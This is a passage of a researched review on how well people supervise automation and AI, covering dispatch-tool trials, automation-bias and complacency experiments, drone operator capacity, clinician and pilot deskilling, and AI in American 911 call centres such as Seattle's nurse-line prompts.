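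The evidence for the improvement is fragile. The P value was .047, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random seed used to fill in missing data can change whether the result is significant. They also stopped before reaching the 1,500 situations they had planned. Some dispatchers may have tried again when the tool showed them nothing, since 200 of the 350 comparisons excluded as protocol violations had started in the group without it. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias and have "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial.

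Dispatchers did respond to this tool. They sent the ambulance to the patient it recommended 80.9 percent of the time when they could see the recommendation, and 54.0 percent when they could not. One likely reason is that following it required no extra resources. The ambulance was going to one of the waiting patients anyway, whereas a Copenhagen dispatcher who followed a false alert tied up an ambulance and a physician.

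On average, overruling the tool made dispatchers less accurate. Always following it would have sent the ambulance to the sickest patient 72.2 percent of the time. The screen marked the tool's high-confidence choices in red and its low-confidence ones in orange. Red choices were right 78.5 percent of the time and orange ones 67.4 percent, but dispatchers followed both about equally often (81.7 and 80.3 percent). A supervisor who overrules good and bad advice at the same rate adds little, even if the overall override rate seems reasonable.

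Most other recent dispatch research does not test supervision. Eleven of the eighteen studies in Lee and colleagues' review developed a model on past records and tested it on other records from the same source. In another, the language model GPT-4o Mini chose the most urgent of several ambulance requests, and its choices matched paramedics' choices 76.5 percent of the time. Such results help a service decide whether software is worth trying, but they do not show what a dispatcher will do when the software is wrong.

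### Watching gauges

Planting errors in live emergency calls would be unethical, so experimenters plant them in simulators. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a well-known example in which 40 people used a flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed.

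The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching its failures. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently with either kind of automation.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), an earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues from the same laboratory, describes such an experiment in more detail. Each ten-minute block contained sixteen faults, of which the automation caught fourteen at high reliability and nine at low reliability. After the fourth block, people whose automation changed in reliability were catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low in the group whose automation had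 constant reliability. The experimenters then switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

When the automation's reliability stayed constant, complacency did not differ significantly between good and poor systems. People who had to catch seven missed faults in every block became about as complacent as those who had to catch two. The researchers suspected that people form an early impression of a steady system and then stop revising it. If that is right, a call centre cannot assume that mediocre triage software will keep its staff alert.

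In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied how people miss problems that an automated aid doesn't flag (errors of omission) and follow its wrong instructions (errors of commission). According to the abstract, participants without an aid outperformed those with one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated this difference as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

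*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulator through 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. It gave wrong instructions for six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

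Overall, however, the students with the aid did better. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others, because they gained more on the 88 events where the aid worked than they lost on the twelve where it failed. At those rates, students would have done better without the aid only if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events. The abstract's claim is therefore true only of the events that the aid got wrong. An emergency service could still be worse off despite a better average, if its software failed mainly on the rare calls where somebody was dying.

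The students underestimated the aid. They thought it was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, yet many still followed it when their own instruments contradicted it. Telling dispatchers that software makes mistakes may therefore achieve little, since people can believe this and defer to the software anyway.

### Taking over after a failure

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how well people do this in a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies coded rules. They varied how much control people kept and then made the system fail. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had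 been passively taking in the system's answers instead of working through the problem themselves. People who kept more control lost less awareness.

This happened within a single experiment, so lost skill is unlikely to explain it. A dispatcher whose screen goes blank may be slow at first because they have not been following where the ambulances are.

Performance also depends on which part of the task the computer does. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had thirty students remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. The experiment compared ten ways of dividing the work between person and computer. Students removed the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They removed fewer when the computer also helped to generate strategies, perhaps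 because they had more options to consider. A dispatch screen that offers four possible ambulances could slow dispatchers down in the same way.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people benefited most in normal operation when the computer carried out the actions, but that they then recovered worse when it failed. Endsley reported in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* that recovery was slowest when people had lined up tasks in advance for the computer to work through. A drone pilot who loads a whole search pattern and turns to something else is in a similar position if the automation fails halfway.

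### One pilot and several drones

Some drone-as-first-responder programmes want one pilot to supervise several aircraft. Researchers estimate how many a person can manage with a measure called fan-out, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) set out in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

The neglect time, $NT$, is how long a drone can work usefully without attention. The interaction time, $IT$, is how long the pilot needs to deal with the drone before it can work alone again. If a drone searching a riverbank can fly for 90 seconds before it needs a decision, and each decision takes the pilot 30 seconds, the pilot has time to deal with three other drones while the first flies by itself. The fan-out is therefore $90/30 + 1 = 4$.

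With four drones, this pilot is busy every second. Each drone needs 30 seconds of attention in every 120, and four times 30 is 120. If one decision takes a minute because a figure in the water might be a person, the other drones have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the waiting time, $WT$:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

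If each drone waits 15 seconds for the pilot to notice that it needs attention and another 15 while the pilot finishes with a different drone, the fan-out drops to $90/60 + 1 = 2.5$, or two drones in practice. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, including waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, and most of the delay came from pilots losing awareness of the situation. Greater autonomy only partly solved this. Even when the drones acted by themselves unless the pilot objected, loss of awareness cut the predicted capacity by 36 percent.

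The formula gives an average and treats the drones as independent. Drones sent to the same fire could easily all need attention at once, when the wind changes or the radio link degrades. A service that staffed its control room for the average would have too few pilots at those times.

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared manual control of simulated drones with management by consent, in which the operator approves each action, and management by exception, in which the operator can only veto actions. Twelve people controlled one, two or four drones under each arrangement. The computer's advice was always correct for half of them and correct 95 percent of the time for the other half, but nobody told them which. Management by consent had clear performance advantages over both management by exception and manual control.

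The study had only twelve participants, and only six of them ever saw bad advice, so it is weak evidence for choosing consent in a police or fire service. Consent also takes up the pilot's time. If approvals added 10 seconds to each interaction in the riverbank example, the fan-out without waiting would fall from 4 to 3.25. A service that wanted the benefits of consent would have to give each pilot fewer drones than management by exception seems to allow.

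Alerts can reduce a pilot's workload, but false alarms and missed failures harm performance in different ways. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, ran two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Each person flew one simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with help from an imperfect alarm. When a low-reliability alarm often sounded for no reason, people handled system failures less well. When it often stayed silent during a real failure, people did worse at their other tasks, presumably because they had to keep checking the gauges themselves.

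Dixon and Wickens use "compliance" for acting when the alarm sounds and "reliance" for not checking the gauges while it is silent. The two were fairly independent. The Copenhagen trial found little compliance, but it did not test whether dispatchers relaxed when no alert appeared, because it included only calls that the model had flagged. A dispatcher could disregard alerts and still be reassured when none appeared, although the model was down for a quarter of calls, which made the absence of an alert less informative than it might have been.

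### When a human and AI together do worse than one alone

Humans and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, according to *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. On average the combination fell short by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. AI usually improved on what people did alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but adding a person often made the results worse than the AI's own.

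Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Combinations did better on tasks where people had to create something, but tended to do worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that required a decision, as supervising dispatch software does.

The Swedish trial fits this pattern. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient 62.5 percent of the time without the tool and 68.3 percent of the time with it. If they had always followed the tool, the figure would have been 72.2 percent. The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has become far more capable since. If the pattern still holds, adding a person will lower average performance on more tasks than it did then.

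This result does not justify removing dispatchers, because the comparison with AI alone assumes that the AI is running. In Copenhagen, the model detected 85.0 percent of cardiac arrests in the three-quarters of calls it processed. Without dispatchers to handle the other quarter, it would have detected about 64 percent overall, compared with the dispatchers' 77.5 percent. Larger servers would have let the model process most of the remaining calls, but every system has some downtime.

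Gaube and colleagues describe three ways in which oversight can reduce harm: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving "synergy", where the human and AI together do better than either alone. They consider synergy the most demanding, and the meta-analysis shows that it is uncommon, at least in decision tasks. A service that keeps people mainly to cover outages should test how well they take over, and should not expect them to improve the software's average performance by second-guessing it.

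### Why a few hours cannot stand in for years

Nearly all the laboratory experiments lasted no more than a few hours. Skitka's students flew for a little over an hour, and Kaber and Endsley's worked through four ten-minute trials. Such sessions can show lapses of attention and undue deference, but they are far too short to show skills fading. Most participants had also just learned the task, so they had no long-practised skill to lose.

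Short experiments can even be falsely reassuring. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, people did a task by hand for ten minutes, let the computer do it for ten, and then took it back, four times over. Their performance showed no lasting loss when they took the task back. This finding is useful for systems that often hand work back and forth, but it is not evidence about a dispatcher who last triaged a call unaided two years ago.

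Planted failures are also much more common than real ones should be. In Parasuraman's experiment, the automation missed at least two faults every ten minutes, which participants then had to catch. If triage software made one serious error in a thousand calls, each participant would have to sit through about a thousand calls to get one chance to catch an error. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could limit performance even at 99 percent reliability or above, but the experiment tested reliability only up to 87.5 percent.

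Over the almost four years of the Swedish trial, Spangler and colleagues found no significant trend in how often dispatchers followed the tool. Their best estimate was that the odds of following it fell by about 2 percent a month (P = .07). Over 46 months that would compound to a fall of about 60 percent, equivalent to following the tool 88 percent of the time at the start and 74 percent at the end. The data are also compatible with no change, but if there was a drift, it was towards following the tool less often rather than rubber-stamping its choices.

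Dispatchers' accuracy without the tool also stayed level, but this is weak evidence that they kept their skill, because they hardly used the tool. They made 1,845 comparisons in those 46 months, or about 40 a month, nearly all of them at a single centre until the last half-year, and they set priorities for most patients without its help. The trend also describes whole centres, whose staff may have changed, rather than individual dispatchers. Finally, the trial randomly hid the tool's choice in about half of the comparisons, so dispatchers kept practising the judgement whose loss it would have had to detect.

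## Measurements of professional skill before and after automation

Most of the evidence on whether skill declines over months or years comes from two other professions, airline pilots and endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera). Software now does part of the monitoring in both jobs, but people still do some of the work without it, so researchers can measure their unaided performance.

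### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Endoscopists with higher rates tend to prevent more cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the live video. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, they raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points.

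Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The tool then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers looked back at examinations done without AI and compared those from roughly the three months before installation with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, while doctors were getting used to the tool.

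Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 patients when they used AI. This was lower than their unaided rate a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. Someone who compared only the AI and non-AI days of that winter would have concluded that AI raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI in this way, because doctors in the comparison group have been using it on other patients. The Copenhagen trial of cardiac-arrest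 alerts may have the same problem, because dispatchers who saw no alert on one call were getting alerts on others.

### What else could explain the fall

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter might explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas to find, detection would have fallen whether or not AI was used, which would also explain the low rate with AI.

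Another possible explanation is that the doctors rushed. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when most of the inspection happens. But the total workload may have grown much less than those counts suggest, because the counts leave out the screening examinations that had stopped.

When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the tool was introduced. But the age adjustment was crude, with only two groups (under 60, and 60 and over), and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients.

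The fall was also uneven. Rates dropped by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres that started highest, but by only 0.8 and 3.8 points at the others, as calculated from the published counts. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Much of this pattern could arise if a few doctors had an unusually good autumn and then returned to their normal level. That probably does not explain the whole fall, because excluding the best centre still leaves a drop from 24.7 to 20.2 percent.

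Even if the fall is real and AI caused it, three months is a short time for people with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues assume that the doctors came to rely on the tool and were then less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If they are right, the doctors could still find adenomas but had stopped looking as hard, which is closer to complacency than to deskilling and probably easier to reverse.

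In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable reading, which they called "skill reallocation". They proposed that doctors who leave the spotting of growths to a tool may pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. The Polish figures are compatible with this, since doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and found cancer in eight patients compared with six before. These numbers are too small to settle the question, and a doctor who has reallocated attention is still worse at spotting growths when the tool is off.

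In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect was real. Sánchez (2026) also grades the finding as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

In a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

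| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. This is evidence against lasting harm, but it does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The tool had not helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors did benefit from it, but they were still learning, and ordinary improvement over the average of about 17 months between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

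Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference in timing that might reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once people stop using the tool. That would do little to help emergency service staff during an outage, because they, like the Polish doctors, would have been using the software until very recently.

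The longest record comes from a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched examinations there over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. If AI steadily eroded skill, the decline should have been larger after three years than after three months. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but cautions that the study team included developers of the AI system and that the study left out beginners. Because half of the rooms had no AI, doctors also kept far more unaided practice than a service would normally provide.

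The choice of measure matters too. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. It attributes this to the tool drawing attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The Japanese study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed despite the matching. Still, a call centre that tracked only its overall triage accuracy could miss a similar shift in attention from serious cases to minor ones.

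### Airline pilots without their automation

Pilots have supervised automation for much longer than endoscopists have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

The pilots' ability to read the instruments and handle the controls had held up fairly well, although only two of them ever practised with all the automatic aids off. During the arrival, for example, pilots flying without the autopilot or its guidance display strayed off course once in 48 opportunities. They missed their assigned altitude five times, compared with once when using the autopilot.

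Pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could still operate the beacon equipment. They made these errors because they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next, which the computer normally tracks for them.

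The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made instruments fail. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Twelve still followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude, including all five who did not check the other altimeters. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots triggered the stall warning, and half triggered it at least four times. These pilots noticed the problem and still handled it badly, so an emergency service that tests only whether its staff notice a software error would miss this kind of failure.

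Casner and colleagues asked the 16 pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56). This may mean that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing keep their skills, which would be encouraging for supervisors. But the sample is small, and the correlation may instead reflect a tendency for weaker navigators to daydream more.

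The study tested each pilot once. All of them had trained in beacon navigation, but nobody had given them the same test before they began to rely on the flight computer, so the size of any decline is unknown. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that had a proper baseline but involved no automation. In 1971, Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. They found the same division between handling skills, which had survived well, and memory for procedures and other cognitive skills, which had deteriorated significantly.

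In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, using only basic instrument readings. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than time since flight school or total flying experience did.

This is compatible with Casner's finding that handling skills last, because the two studies measured errors differently. Casner counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged how far pilots strayed from the ideal path, which would reveal rustiness much sooner. Their comparison is also better evidence about practice than about automation, because a long-haul pilot would make few landings even in an old aircraft. The useful result for an emergency service is that long experience did not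 make up for a lack of recent practice.

Managers cannot rely on people's own assessments of their skill. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their performance on every manoeuvre fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

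### The regulator's alert and the missing measurements

On 4 January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), encouraging them to promote manual flying when appropriate. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the agency had seen an increase in manual handling errors in flight data and warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. The business-aviation association NBAA (2013) told its members that the FAA recommended crews fly by hand when their workload was low.

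The alert was sensible advice, but three years later the agency could not tell whether pilots were following it by practising more. Gan and Gan report that in 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found no process for ensuring that pilots who trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The agency was not well placed even to determine how often pilots flew manually.

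Advice is still a common response. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, revised its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) in June 2025, and the bulletin makes only non-mandatory recommendations. Pilots may have reasons to ignore such advice. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press report from Halldale, describes pilots who avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off alerts in the airline's flight-data monitoring. A call-taker whose quality score drops after every slow or unusual call would have a similar reason to follow the software.

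### How far this carries over to call-takers and drone crews

Gan and Gan surveyed the evidence in September 2026 and cited no measurement of skill among dispatchers or drone crews. The Swedish trial tracked decisions that dispatchers made without its tool, but the dispatchers used the tool too rarely to lose much practice.

Call triage consists mostly of remembering what to ask, keeping track of the answers and recognising when something does not fit. Automation may erode these skills. They resemble the ones Casner's pilots had trouble with, and Gan and Gan cite research showing that cognitive skills fade faster with disuse than physical ones. A call-taker who reads the caller a fixed list of questions still gets some practice on every call, even if software then sets the priority. The risk is greater where the software also chooses the questions or talks to the caller.

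Drone pilots need to handle the controls, keep track of where the aircraft is, and interpret unusual readings. The first skill might last while the other two fade. But Casner and colleagues warn that handling skills last only if pilots first learn them thoroughly. A police drone pilot who has always flown an aircraft that steadies itself may have little manual skill to retain.

Call-takers may also get less feedback on their mistakes than pilots or endoscopists. A pilot who drifts off course can see it on the instruments within seconds, and an endoscopist learns from the laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma. A call-taker who gives a stroke too low a priority may never find out unless the service links its call records to hospital records. Without that link, handling extra calls unaided would give call-takers practice but few chances to correct their mistakes, and the service could not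 measure a decline in their skill.

Where staff turnover is high, the question becomes whether new staff ever learn the skill. The Polish endoscopists and the 747 pilots had learned their work long before the studies tested them, so they risked losing a skill they already had. In a call centre where many people leave within a few years, most of the staff could soon be people who had never triaged a call without software. The service could not then test the same people before and after automation, and would have to compare new recruits with earlier ones who had trained without the software. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists are the nearest match to such recruits, and they did not get worse. But each of them had already done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so their results cannot show what happens to someone who has the tool from the first day.

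## AI in working emergency call centres

Some American emergency call centres have used AI on live 911 calls since late 2023. No known test has compared their staff's unaided skill before and after the AI was introduced, so the evidence comes from newspaper investigations, the agencies' own statements and surveys that software companies helped to run. These sources can at least show which tasks the agencies handed over, what their staff can still refuse and what anyone measured afterwards.

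### How far the software has spread

In October 2023, fewer than a dozen localities in seven states were using or testing AI in their call centres, according to Route Fifty's *AI bots are helping 911 dispatchers with their workload* (2023). Those systems handled only non-emergency calls, which usually come in on a separate number but go to the same staff. But call centres were already starting to use AI on emergency calls. That autumn, New Orleans let an AI agent answer some 911 calls, and in December Seattle's software began prompting dispatchers during medical calls.

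The latest figures are much larger but harder to interpret. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 percent of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals. That group would include any centre that runs AI on every call, and might include one that has only watched a vendor's demonstration. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) came out a day later and appears to describe the same survey. Its figure is presumably higher because it also counts centres that are only "exploring" AI.

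APCO International, an association for public-safety communications staff, carried out the survey with RapidSOS, which sells technology to emergency call centres and benefits if AI looks popular. The percentage of centres is based on individuals' answers, so a large centre could be counted several times, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. The survey is good evidence that interest in AI is widespread, but it doesn't reliably show how many centres let AI influence a decision.

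Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* describes an earlier survey that shows more clearly what the software does. In that survey, 42 percent of centres were not using AI but were interested in it, so the matching number is a coincidence. Of the centres that had adopted AI, 25 percent used it for live transcription and 19 percent for translation. Only 10 percent were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. A bad transcript can mislead a call-taker, but the call-taker has also heard the caller and still makes the decision.

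### Why agencies hand work over

Call centres are short of staff. The U.S. Fire Administration's *New Survey of Emergency Communications Center Personnel Offers Insight* (2023) summarises a 2023 survey with 841 responses, in which 82 percent of centres reported that they were understaffed and struggling to hire. By 2025, burnout had replaced staffing as the top concern in the same annual survey, according to *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) from NENA, a professional association for 911 staff. Police1 reports that more than one in five recruits fail to complete their initial training, so hiring more people only partly solves the problem.

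Many calls to emergency centres are minor. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes short-staffed centres that now use AI for non-emergency calls. Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* quotes a complaint that call-takers train like Navy SEALs and then spend 70 percent of their time as "mall cops". Moving minor calls to software would give staff more time for emergencies, and perhaps more practice at them. But recruits would lose easy calls on which they could learn to question callers, and someone would still have to notice when a supposedly minor call was about an emergency such as a stroke.

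Some of the claimed benefits don't require handing any judgement to AI. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, lists software that filters out background noise, transcribes and translates calls, and alerts the call-taker to keywords. A call-taker who speaks only English can do more for a Spanish-speaking caller with an instant translation than while waiting for an interpreter. On speed, CISA says only that keyword alerts "may reduce response times".

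Vendors helped produce much of the evidence about these pressures. Carbyne, which supplies the New Orleans software, runs the annual survey jointly with NENA. PowerDMS, which sells software for managing policies and training, warns in *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* that agencies are adopting AI without consistent policies or training. The shortages are probably still real, since agencies and reporters also describe them.

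The 2025 survey also found that system outages were increasing. A centre that uses software to cover its vacancies has fewer people to fall back on during an outage. If software takes 20 percent of the calls and the centre employs just enough people for the rest, each person's workload rises by a quarter when the software fails. Refresher training would help staff handle those calls well, but it would not provide more people to answer them.

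### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

The fullest public account of AI in an American dispatch room is *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation. In 2019, the Seattle Fire Department agreed to share recordings of 911 calls with Corti, the Danish company whose model the Copenhagen trial tested. Around the same time, the department rebuilt its call-taking process with custom Corti software. Seattle's medical director, Michael Sayre, was one of the Copenhagen trial's authors.

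At first, the department used Corti's AI only to review completed calls. Department staff could listen to just a small percentage of medical calls, but the software could quickly check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions in many more. In December 2023, the department began using the software during live calls as well, and it now monitors every 911 medical call. When a call seems suitable for a nurse line in Texas, the software shows the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer.

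American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. The department's assistant chief, Chris Lombard, told the newspaper that dispatchers have final authority and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. This keeps a human in the loop, because a call goes to the nurse line only if a dispatcher sends it there.

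A false alert in Copenhagen could waste a crew's time, but the crew would discover the mistake on arrival. A Seattle dispatcher who acts on a wrong prompt delays help for someone who needs it, and may never learn of the mistake. In 2022, the department exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from the city's response-time standards, and the city does not track how long those patients wait.

One death shows how serious a mistaken transfer to the nurse line can be. In 2022, a dispatcher transferred Pamela Hogan, 71, to the line. According to her estate's lawsuit against the city and AMR, she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, called 911 back several times, and died without receiving care. AMR settled the suit in the summer of 2026. The live prompts began more than a year after her call, so the case is evidence about the nurse line and the dispatchers who used it without them.

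#### What a 32 percent rise can mean

In a 2024 Corti news release, Sayre credited the prompts with a 50 percent increase in transfers to the nurse line. A department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32 percent in May 2026. Corti says the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

Even the corrected figure does not show whether dispatchers were supervising the software well. Before the prompts, they may have been overlooking callers who suited the nurse line, in which case the prompts fixed a human error. Or the prompts may have led them to send callers to the nurse line whom they would otherwise have rightly kept. Part of the increase could also be unrelated to the software, since a simple before-and-after comparison would include the effects of any change in the mix of calls or in the department's policy.

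The error rate among the additional transfers matters more than the average error rate. Suppose that dispatchers used to transfer 1,000 callers a year, and that 2 percent of them, or 20 people, urgently needed an ambulance. A 32 percent rise adds 320 transfers. If most of those were borderline cases and 10 percent were mistakes, dangerous transfers would rise from 20 to 52. The overall error rate would still be only 3.9 percent, which might not alarm anyone who looked at the average. If the extra callers were as suitable as the earlier ones, dangerous transfers would rise only to about 26. These error rates are invented, and the department has not published the data needed to calculate real ones.

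Some dispatchers used the nurse line much more than others, and Sayre had hoped the prompts would make them more consistent. He told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. The result disappointed the department, but it is mildly reassuring about automation bias. If every dispatcher had obeyed the software, their transfer rates should have moved closer together. Some dispatchers may still accept nearly every prompt while others ignore them all, and neither would be good supervision.

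Those differences between dispatchers would also let the department test whether the extra transfers harm callers. If calls go to whichever dispatcher is free, then dispatchers who transfer many callers and those who transfer few should be dealing with similar patients. Worse results for callers who reached the dispatchers who transfer more would suggest that the extra transfers were doing harm. The test would require hospital records and ambulance waiting times, including the waits that the city does not track.

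The city pays Corti about $260,000 a year, but Lombard said the department had no metrics to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more urgent calls. The rise in transfers suggests that prompts can change what dispatchers do during a call. It does not show whether callers are better off, which is more important to establish before the prompts are used for people who may be having a stroke or a heart attack. Such prompts could save lives by pointing out something the dispatcher had missed, but a wrong one would also do more damage than on a less urgent call.

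#### Questions from the council

The newspaper's reporting led a city council committee to question fire officials later in 2026, as Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins stressed that dispatchers were still in control and could choose whether to send a call to the nurse line. Council member Rob Saka welcomed this and said it was important for humans to remain in the loop. Officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program's effectiveness, but did not immediately give details.

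Scoggins's assurance concerns who has the authority to decide. To judge how well dispatchers use that authority, the council would also need to know, for example, how often they reject prompts and whether the rejected prompts are worse than the accepted ones. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers had full authority to overrule the tool, but they overruled its good and bad advice at almost the same rate.

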